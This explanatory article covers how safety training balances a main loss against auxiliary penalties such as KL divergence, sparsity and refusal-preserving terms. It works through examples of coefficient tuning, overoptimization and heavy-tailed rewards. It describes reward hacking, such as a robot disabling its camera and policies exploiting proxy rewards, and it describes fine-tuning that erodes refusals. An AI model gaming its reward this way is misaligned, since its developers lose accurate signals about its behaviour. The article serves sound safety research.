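# Auxiliary regularizers in safety training and the fragility of loss balancing

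## What is an auxiliary regularizer, and why do safety methods use one?

An auxiliary regularizer is an extra term that researchers add to the main training objective to discourage an unwanted side effect or encourage a property that the main objective leaves out. The main objective is the loss or reward that training is mainly meant to improve, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text. A number called the coefficient, or weight, multiplies the extra term and sets its strength. Many methods for making language models safer have this form, so their results depend partly on the choice of coefficient.

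### Losses, gradient steps and the weighted sum

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. It depends on the model's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Training repeats this step many thousands of times on successive batches of data. Some choices in training are random, such as the order of the data. The seed is the number that fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce somewhat different models.

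With a regularizer, each step follows the gradient of a weighted sum:

L = L_main + λ·L_aux

Here λ is the coefficient. If researchers set it before training and never change it, the extra term is a fixed penalty. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error to increase a reward, researchers subtract the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to a loss.

The two loss terms can conflict even in a model with a single parameter θ. Let L_main = (θ − 4)², which is lowest at θ = 4, and L_aux = θ², which is lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 1, the gradient of L_main is −6 and the gradient of L_aux is +2, so a step on L_main alone would raise θ and a step on L_aux alone would lower it. Training on L_main + λL_aux with λ = 1 gives a combined gradient of −4, and a step of size 0.1 takes θ from 1 to 1.4. With λ = 5, the combined gradient is −6 + 10 = 4, and the same step size takes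 θ from 1 to 0.6. With λ = 3, the two terms cancel and θ stays at 1. Over a full run, θ settles at 4/(1 + λ).

In a real model each gradient has billions of components, and two gradients may have the same sign in some and opposite signs in others. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a method for fine-tuning models without losing their safety training. It treats two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which means that a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other.

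No value of θ in the example brings both losses to zero. Between 0 and 4, lowering one loss raises the other. The outcomes in that range form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The point θ = 5 is not on the front, because θ = 3 has the same main loss of 1 and a smaller auxiliary loss, 9 instead of 25. In this example, each λ selects a point on the front, and every point except θ = 0 has a λ that leads to it. With neural networks, some points on the front may have no such λ, which is one reason weighted sums are hard to tune.

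Other areas of machine learning use auxiliary regularizers too. Weight decay, for example, adds a penalty on the squared size of a model's parameters. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) gives examples from across the field and argues that all of them are problems with several objectives, though practitioners seldom treat them that way.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

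Several kinds of extra term need to measure how far the model has drifted during training from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier version of it. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often the version that has already learned to follow instructions.

A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible continuations, so comparing two models means comparing two distributions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

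KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

For each outcome x, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then averages these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in only two ways, by refusing or by complying. The reference model Q refuses with probability 0.9, and after some training the new model P refuses with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

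KL(P‖Q) = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The divergence between two identical models is zero. If the reference model had refused with probability 0.99, the divergence would be about 1.61, because the new model would put half its probability on something the reference model almost never did. Swapping the models changes the result to about 0.37 in the first case, KL(Q‖P), so the divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. Reinforcement learning usually puts the new model first. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so trainers sample text from the new model and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to it, as Lambert explains.

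The KL divergence compares only outputs. Other loss terms act on the representation, the vector of internal activations that a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. Much of this work assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. For example, a "refusal direction" is a direction along which activations differ between requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers.

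### Why the main objective is not enough

Sometimes the main objective leaves out a property that designers want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward, and the robot will probably break it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can hardly add one for every object the robot might damage. The paper therefore discusses an "impact regularizer", a general penalty on changes to the environment.

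A side-effect penalty is hard to define. Penalizing any departure from the initial state would give a robot a reason to resist changes that people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stood still avoids this, but standing still can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the general form as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation from a baseline state. The coefficient λ must both set the trade-off between reward and deviation and convert between their units, since delivered boxes and broken vases have no common scale.

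Even a well-chosen λ can't fix a badly chosen term. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is oxygen or poison. A high λ makes the system shut the plant down, while a lower one lets it choose a process that releases little waste, most of it toxic.

In language models, training on the main objective can damage a property that the model already has. This commonly happens in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished chat model further on examples of a particular task. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the loss is the average negative log-probability of the example answers. The examples contain no harmful content and no refusals, so the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Training on them nevertheless disrupts refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly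 Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar effects from harmful data, narrow training on insecure computer code, and ordinary benign data. To limit such damage, *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) proposes keeping the fine-tuning loss and adding a penalty on changes to the scores that the model gives to a chosen set of "safety tokens", which are words or word-pieces that matter for safe answers.

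Reinforcement learning can also do damage, because it usually trains on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that do not serve the intended goal. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot whose reward depends on seeing no mess disables its vision. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and nonsense among the signs that a language model has been optimized too much against a reward. A penalty on drift from the reference model limits how far training can go in that direction but does not correct the faulty score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge".

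### Four families of extra term

KL penalties keep a model's outputs close to those of the reference model. In reinforcement learning, they protect the fluency and general ability the model gained in earlier training, and their coefficient is usually written β. SafeGrad applies a KL term to a small set of harmful prompts, with the reference model first in the formula, to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents leave out the KL penalty.

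Sparsity terms protect the readability of a model's internals. Their main use is in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Accurate reconstruction is the main objective here, but, as *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, an SAE could achieve it without separating the activations into meaningful parts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, therefore minimise

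‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ f_i·‖W_i‖

averaged over the training data. In this formula x is the original activation vector, x̂ the reconstruction, f_i the strength of feature i and W_i the vector that the feature contributes. The factor ‖W_i‖ closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise shrink every f_i and lengthen every W_i, which would cut the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers track the result with L0, the average number of features active on one token. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, and point out that the figure means something only relative to the way they rescale the activations.

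Orthogonality terms keep features separate, so that an intervention on one does not disturb the rest. If two feature directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, adding one unit of the first also raises the reading for the second by 0.6. If they are at right angles, the second reading does not change. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) penalises the sum of the squared dot products over pairs of features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines sparsity and orthogonality terms in a three-part loss, which leaves two coefficients to set.

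Losses that steer representations act directly on a model's activations. Some limit how much these activations change. LDIFS, one of the methods in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), penalises the distance that internal features move during fine-tuning, so that the model retains concepts it has already learned. *RefusalGuard* (2026) aims to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. Other methods push activations away from harmful content. They typically use one loss term for a forget set, the data whose influence the method should remove, and another for a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same.

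### Preferences and requirements

A fixed penalty expresses a preference against an unwanted outcome, which a large enough gain on the main objective can outweigh. A requirement is a limit that an acceptable model has to meet, even if its performance suffers. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) bases its argument on this difference. It writes a requirement as a constraint, minimising f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε, where f is the task loss, g is the quantity to control and ε is the limit. The fixed-penalty version minimises f(x) + c·g(x), where c is a fixed weight, and no longer includes the limit ε.

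In the one-parameter example, suppose that L_aux must not exceed 1, so θ must not exceed 1. A coefficient of λ = 3 meets this limit exactly. If the task then changes so that L_main = (θ − 8)², the same coefficient gives θ = 2 and L_aux = 4, which is four times the limit. An explicit constraint, L_aux ≤ 1, would not have needed to change with the task.

Fixed penalties are still popular, for reasons that Ramirez and colleagues give. A weighted sum is a single number that standard training software can minimise using only its gradient, and each step takes about as much computation as a step on one loss. A penalty also often describes the goal more accurately than a hard limit does. For example, no obvious threshold separates enough sparsity from too little, so a hard limit would be arbitrary.

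Refusing to help with serious harm looks much more like a requirement. Yet Yi and colleagues observe that existing methods for safe fine-tuning often minimise the user's task loss plus a coefficient times a safety loss, so training can trade refusal for task performance. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had allowed for either approach. Their impact regularizer could give an agent a preference for minimal side effects or a limited "budget" of impact.

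The confidence these methods deserve depends on three questions. How much do outcomes change when the loss weights change? Do published results look better than they should because researchers try many weights and report the best results? Would training be more reliable if the gradient came from a single loss and the safety requirement were imposed another way, such as through the choice of data or the model's architecture?

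## Why is a weighted sum of losses hard to tune?

A coefficient sets how much a change in one loss counts relative to a change in another, but researchers usually care about the final value of each loss. The values that a given coefficient produces depend on the units of each loss, the data and the model, so researchers have to find a good coefficient by trial and error. In some problems, no coefficient produces the values they want.

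### What a coefficient fixes

Training on a weighted sum settles where the gradient of the sum is zero:

∇L_main + λ∇L_aux = 0, or equivalently ∇L_main = −λ∇L_aux

This stationarity condition means that the two gradients point in opposite directions and the main one is λ times as long as the auxiliary one. In the earlier one-parameter example, with L_main = (θ − 4)² and L_aux = θ², the condition holds at θ = 1 when λ = 3. From that point, lowering L_aux by 0.01 raises L_main by about 0.03.

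The condition contains only the slopes of the losses, not their values, so a researcher who wants L_aux to end at 1 can't work out λ from that target alone. She would also need to know both slopes at the end of a training run she hasn't started.

Slopes depend on units. Suppose we record θ in tenths, so that the auxiliary loss becomes (10θ)² = 100θ². The problem is the same, but λ = 3 now gives θ ≈ 0.013 instead of 1, and getting back to θ = 1 takes λ = 0.03. *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) describes this problem in a network trained both to label the objects in an image and to estimate how far away they were. The best weights depended on whether distance was measured in metres, centimetres or millimetres. If a loss is a squared distance, switching from metres to millimetres multiplies it by a million.

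Small details of the code can also change the balance between the losses. If a program averages the main loss over a batch of examples but sums the auxiliary loss, doubling the batch size doubles the auxiliary gradient, which shifts the balance as much as doubling λ. Likewise, a penalty summed over the 200 tokens of a response is 200 times as strong as the same penalty averaged over them. Two papers can therefore report the same λ but give the auxiliary loss very different weight in practice.

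Changing the model or dataset also changes the slopes, which is why λ = 3 overshot the limit in the earlier example once the task changed. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that coefficients rarely transfer from one problem to another.

### When weights can reach every trade-off

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. When both losses are convex, their weighted sum is also convex, so any point where the sum's gradient is zero is a global minimum.

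Ramirez and colleagues use this fact to show when fixed penalties are justified. Under standard conditions, some λ satisfies the stationarity condition at the point with the lowest main loss among those that keep L_aux within a limit. This λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which some automatic methods estimate during training. If both losses are convex, that point also minimises the weighted sum, so a researcher who knew this λ could reach it by ordinary training.

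Training a neural network is not a convex problem in the network's parameters, but some problems become convex when described with different variables. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) discusses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The objective is generally not convex in the model's action probabilities, but it is convex in how often the model visits each situation and takes each action there, provided that every situation comes up often enough. Under these conditions, each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some weight. However, the proof treats the model as a table that can hold any set of probabilities, and a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent all of them.

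Even then, equal steps in the weight do not give equal steps along the front. In the one-parameter example, raising λ from 0 to 1 moves θ from 4 to 2, while raising it from 9 to 10 moves θ only from 0.40 to 0.36. Jiang and colleagues measured this unevenness in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model they trained to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. With evenly spaced weights on the two rewards, the largest gap between neighbouring results was about 5.9 times the smallest. In a simple game that trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, the ratio was about 17. A researcher who tries evenly spaced weights may therefore get several nearly identical models and miss a long stretch of the front.

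### A trade-off that no weight can reach

Ramirez and colleagues adapt a small example from Degrave and Korshunova in which every fixed weight fails. The problem is to minimise the main loss, cos x, while keeping the auxiliary loss, sin x, at or below ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

Let ε = 0.5. Since sin x rises over this range, the limit allows every x up to π/6, where sin x = 0.5. Since cos x falls, the best choice is the largest allowed x, which is π/6, with a main loss of about 0.87.

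The fixed-penalty version minimises cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − λ sin x, which is negative throughout the range for any positive λ. The graph is therefore a dome, and the lowest point of a dome is at one of its ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

- If λ < 1, the minimum is at x = π/2. The auxiliary loss is 1, twice the limit.
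- If λ > 1, the minimum is at x = 0. The auxiliary loss is 0, but the main loss is 1, its worst possible value.
- If λ = 1, the two ends tie.

No value of λ makes the weighted sum cos x + λ sin x smallest at the right answer, x = π/6. The derivative, −sin x + λ cos x, is zero there when λ = tan(π/6) ≈ 0.577, but with that λ the point is the sum's maximum over the range. The sum is about 1.155 at π/6, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at x = π/2.

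The problem comes from the shape of the front. Suppose we plot the main loss on one axis and the auxiliary loss on the other, so that better outcomes lie closer to the origin. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it touches only the last achievable outcome. If the front bows towards the origin, changing λ moves the point of contact smoothly along it. In the cosine example, the front is a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin, so the point of contact is always one of its two ends.

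Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so it may not find the global minimum. The top of the dome is at x = arctan λ. A run that starts to its left ends at 0, and a run that starts to its right ends at π/2. With λ = 0.577, for instance, a run that starts at x = 0.4 ends at 0, although the weighted sum is lower at π/2. Degrave and Korshunova make the general point that, on a front of this shape, tuning changes how many starting points lead to each end but never produces a solution in between.

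Degrave and Korshunova add that most real fronts probably mix the two shapes. A small change in the coefficient can then make the result jump from one part of the front to another, even from the same starting point. Researchers may miss the cause because they usually plot only the total loss, where a jump looks like ordinary sensitivity to a setting. Plotting the two losses against each other over training would make the cause easier to see. Degrave and Korshunova support their argument with toy problems in which changing only the model makes a tunable problem untunable. They don't measure how often this happens in large networks.

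### Does the problem arise in trained models?

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove that adjusting the weights can fail to reach part of the front in simple linear networks trained on several prediction tasks with the same inputs. The tasks share one hidden layer, and each has its own output. The result depends on whether the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks.

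If the layer is wide enough, every task can reach its best possible loss at once. The front shrinks to a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks have to share limited capacity, and the achievable outcomes form several curved surfaces. Balanced outcomes, in which every task does fairly well, can lie in a crease where these surfaces meet. Training on a weighted sum can't settle in such a crease, because the way to lower the total differs from one surface to the next.

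For a hidden layer of one unit, Hu and colleagues show that varying the loss weights can reach the whole Pareto front only if flipping the signs of some tasks' best predictions can leave no two tasks' predictions negatively correlated. If the predictions are drawn at random, the chance that such flips exist shrinks very fast as the number of tasks grows.

They tested the result on a robotics dataset, using a network with a single hidden unit and three tasks that each predict a torque. They trained 100,000 models, each with random weights on the three losses. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. Two methods that combine the separate gradients into a joint update reached balanced outcomes in the middle.

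The proofs cover only linear models with shared inputs whose hidden layer has either one unit or one unit fewer than the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues point out that in experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks, carefully tuned weighted sums have matched or beaten more elaborate methods. One possible reason is that large networks have enough capacity for all their tasks.

Extra model capacity helps only when the losses are compatible in principle. For example, a large enough model can learn both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones. But a penalty on drift from a reference model usually conflicts with the reward at any model size, because the model can't change its behaviour to earn more reward and also stay identical to the reference. A bigger model therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a coefficient for the penalty.

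### What the search costs

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) tried to train a small network with only half its units active. Each unit has a gate that training can close, and the penalty is λ times the expected number of open gates. The network's density is the share of gates that stay open.

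Ramirez and colleagues later repeated the experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started from two coefficients that bracketed the target. λ = 0.001 gave a density of 84.5%, and λ = 1 gave 25.3%. They then searched by bisection. At each step they trained a new network with the coefficient halfway between the current pair on a logarithmic scale, and kept the half of the interval that contained the target. The five steps gave densities of 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, with λ ≈ 0.22. Including the two starting points, the search took seven full training runs. The original experiment needed at least six to come within one percentage point of the target.

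This case was easy because there was only one coefficient, a higher value always gave a sparser network, and the researchers knew from the start that their two endpoints bracketed the target. With three coefficients and seven values for each, trying every combination would take 343 runs. But missing the target did little harm here. Ramirez and colleagues write that too much sparsity hurts performance, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, including the one at 25.3% density.

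In other cases, most coefficients gave useless results. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on two equally large groups of points and required it to put at least 70% of all points in the first group. Since only half of them belong there, the best possible accuracy under this rule is 80%. They tried twenty coefficients from 0 to 100. Up to λ = 1, the rule had almost no effect, and the classifier put about 50% of points in the first group. From λ = 4.6 upwards, it put nearly all of them there, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Only λ = 2.15 gave a result in between, with 76% in the first group and an accuracy of 74%.

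Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw a similar jump in ResNet18, an image network. Density stayed above 80% as the coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude, then fell suddenly below 40%. A finer search might have found values in between. They also quote earlier researchers who ran hundreds of experiments on a larger network, ResNet50, with the same kind of penalty. Those networks either kept their accuracy without becoming sparse, or became sparse and did little better than random guessing.

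Failures of this kind had causes besides the coefficient. In related networks, Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that the gates were learning too slowly to close, and that a much higher learning rate for them fixed this. They also found that, in their set-up, closing a gate lowered the weight-decay penalty as well, so training closed about 60% of the gates in one layer when the target was 30%. A coefficient that works with one set of extra terms may therefore stop working when someone adds another term.

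### A cliff in preference training

A recent language-model experiment shows how narrow the workable range of weights can be. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other, measured against a reference model. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term with weight λ. For this term, the model generates its own responses, and the training program scores each by how much more likely the model is to produce it than the reference model is.

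He et al. varied only λ while training a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They then used GPT-5.2 to judge how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model.

| λ | Highest win rate during training | Win rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 0.01 | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.05 | 86.9% | 54.9% |
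| 0.10 | 83.1% | 2.2% |

The best value of λ is 0.03, and a value less than twice as large ruins the model. A researcher who tried only 0.01 and 0.10, a common spacing for a first search, would have concluded that the extra term was useless at best. The highest win rates rise and fall only gently as λ increases, and the collapse appears only in the column of final win rates. Anyone who stopped each run at its best point would therefore see a method that hardly depends on λ.

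The form of the extra term suggests why the collapse comes late. With the settings that worked best, the term pushes the model further from the reference model, and the push grows as the two models move apart. He and colleagues measured this growth with the coefficient fixed at λ = 0.03. The term's weighted gradient rose about fourteenfold relative to the DPO gradient, from 1.3% of its size a tenth of the way through training to about 18% at the end.

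He and colleagues ran the sweep on one model and one dataset, and they do not report how its results vary across seeds. In their main experiments, the result at λ = 0.03 was stable across three seeds. The extra term also rewards drift from the reference model, whereas the safety penalties described so far discourage it. A penalty that pulls a model back towards a fixed point may well fail more gradually.

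He and colleagues also report that λ = 0.03 worked across all their tasks. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that coefficients rarely transfer, because the same λ may not have given the extra term the same strength each time. The term's gradient is proportional to λ(β₁ − β₂), and they searched over both KL coefficients, β₁ and β₂.

### When a rough setting is enough

Weighted sums can still be a reasonable choice. Kendall and colleagues found weights at which one network outperformed two separate networks on both tasks. Finding those weights took a lot of computation, though, and nearby weights made performance worse on one of the tasks. Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties for requirements but not for soft preferences, and they accept that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result.

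In the bisection search, a team that merely preferred a smaller network could have stopped at the second step, with a density of 54.2%. If its hardware had room for no more than half the units, it would have had to continue, and even the final network, at 50.5%, would have been slightly too large.

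## What does a KL penalty do in reinforcement learning, and does it prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty penalizes a model for producing text that its reference model would rarely produce. It penalizes a reward hack as much as a real improvement that is equally rare. Whether it stops a hack therefore depends on the coefficient β, the scale of the reward and how likely the reference model was to produce the hack.

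### The best policy under a penalty

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model a policy, written π, because it assigns a probability π(y) to each response y that it could give to a prompt. With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward, π_ref is the reference model and the average E runs over responses sampled from π. Writing out the divergence puts both terms under a single average:

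J(π) = −β·E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is not a probability distribution, because its values don't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective can be written in terms of π* as J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula, and adds that π* gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce.

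Suppose that a hack earns a proxy reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The formula gives the hack's share of the best policy's responses:

| β | Hack has reference probability 1% | Hack has reference probability one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With β = 1 the penalty holds the hack close to its original frequency, but with β = 0.1 the policy produces a 1% hack almost every time. Rarity gives limited protection because the divergence grows slowly as a hack becomes rarer. A policy that always produces a response with reference probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p), which is 4.6 for the 1% hack and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million hack. The second hack is 10,000 times rarer, but its divergence is only three times as large.

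The formula depends on rewards only through r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a correct solution and a hack both earn a reward of 1, the best policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model, whatever the value of β.

Among responses with equal rewards, those the reference model rates most likely remain the most likely. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the KL weight β is small and rewards are equal, the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few outcomes to maximising average reward itself. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing its cause, and it needs careful tuning to do so.

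### Does training optimise this objective?

Trainers estimate the divergence from sampled text, one token at a time. Let ρ be the probability that the reference model gives a token, divided by the probability that the current model gives it. Two estimators are common:

K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

In the earlier two-response example, the reference model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and the new model with probability 0.5. A refusal has ρ = 1.8, which gives K1 = −0.59 and K3 = 0.21. A compliant response has ρ = 0.2, which gives K1 = 1.61 and K3 = 0.81. The new model produces each response half the time, so both estimators average 0.51, the true divergence. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples, so many trainers prefer it.

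A KL estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimate for a given text and how often the model produces that text. If trainers add the estimator to the loss, standard software differentiates the estimate but leaves out the change in frequency. If they subtract it from the reward, the update includes only the change in frequency.

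Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the consequences of using each estimator in each place. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Llama unstable except at β = 0.1; Qwen stable at 0.05, unstable at 1 |
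| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

(For Qwen with K1 in the loss, the paper's text and a figure caption disagree about the values between 0.05 and 1.)

Putting the K1 estimator of the KL penalty directly in the loss has no effect on average. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the increases and decreases it causes in them cancel. Whatever β a trainer chooses, the term doesn't pull the model towards its reference and only adds noise.

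Subtracting K3 from the reward can push the model away from the reference model. Suppose the new model refuses with probability 0.95 and the reference model with probability 0.9. K3 is then about 0.001 for a refusal and 0.31 for a compliant response. The larger penalty on compliance makes it rarer still, though it is already rarer than in the reference model.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, brought K3 in the loss into wide use. The gradient of K3 in the loss is that of a different divergence, computed token by token, with the reference model first in the formula. Following this gradient doesn't optimize the objective J, but it still pulls the model towards its reference. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests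 and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. These figures measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so they don't show which version better prevents reward hacking.

When training uses text from an older version of the model, none of the four combinations gives the exact gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, ask what weighting would correct each kind of KL term in that setting. Their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher on competition mathematics than DAPO, a training system without a KL penalty. But they also changed how they weight old samples and update the reference model, so the corrected penalty may account for only part of the gain.

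### Reward overoptimization

Testing whether a penalty prevents reward hacking requires measuring what people want as well as the proxy reward. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score and used the gold model to score its responses.

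The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. The score is back to its starting level at log d = a/b, where d is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave higher gold scores. A larger language model reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

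Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of these runs. When they added one and varied its coefficient, β, a stronger penalty made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending the run early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. On this evidence, β changes where the model stops on the gold-score curve but doesn't raise the curve. Stopping near the peak is still valuable, but developers without a gold model need fresh human judgments to find it.

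These results come from GPT-3-era models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similarly shaped curve in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold score, the same formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

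### Rewards with heavy tails

For some reward functions, no KL coefficient is large enough to prevent reward hacking. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extremely large values are rare in such a distribution, but a policy can produce them more often while incurring only a small KL penalty.

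The proof constructs a new policy from the reference model. It picks a large threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, where c is any fixed number. It changes nothing else except to scale down the other responses evenly. Each favoured response earns more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is approximately

(c/t)·log((c/t) / P(U > t))

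where P(U > t) is the chance that the reference model's response earns more than t. The table shows what happens with c = 10 if this chance is t⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, or e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

| Threshold t | Probability above t in the new policy | KL with tail t⁻³ | KL with tail e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy keeps its gain of at least 10 while the divergence falls towards zero. The same construction works for a gain of 1,000 or a million, so no fixed β limits the gain. In the light-tailed case, a given gain always requires some minimum divergence.

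Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference model has almost the same average V. If the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore get an enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference model.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing during training, which could leave room for real improvement. Reassuringly, they also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero.

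Current reward models may well fall into the safe case, where scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence (nats are the units when using natural logarithms) and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

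Gao and colleagues nevertheless found overoptimization with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors are not independent of true value, in that responses that exploit the reward model also tend to be worse. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem but not ordinary hacking. In the first example, the reward never exceeded 1, and the hack still took over at β = 0.1.

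### When the reference model is an imitation

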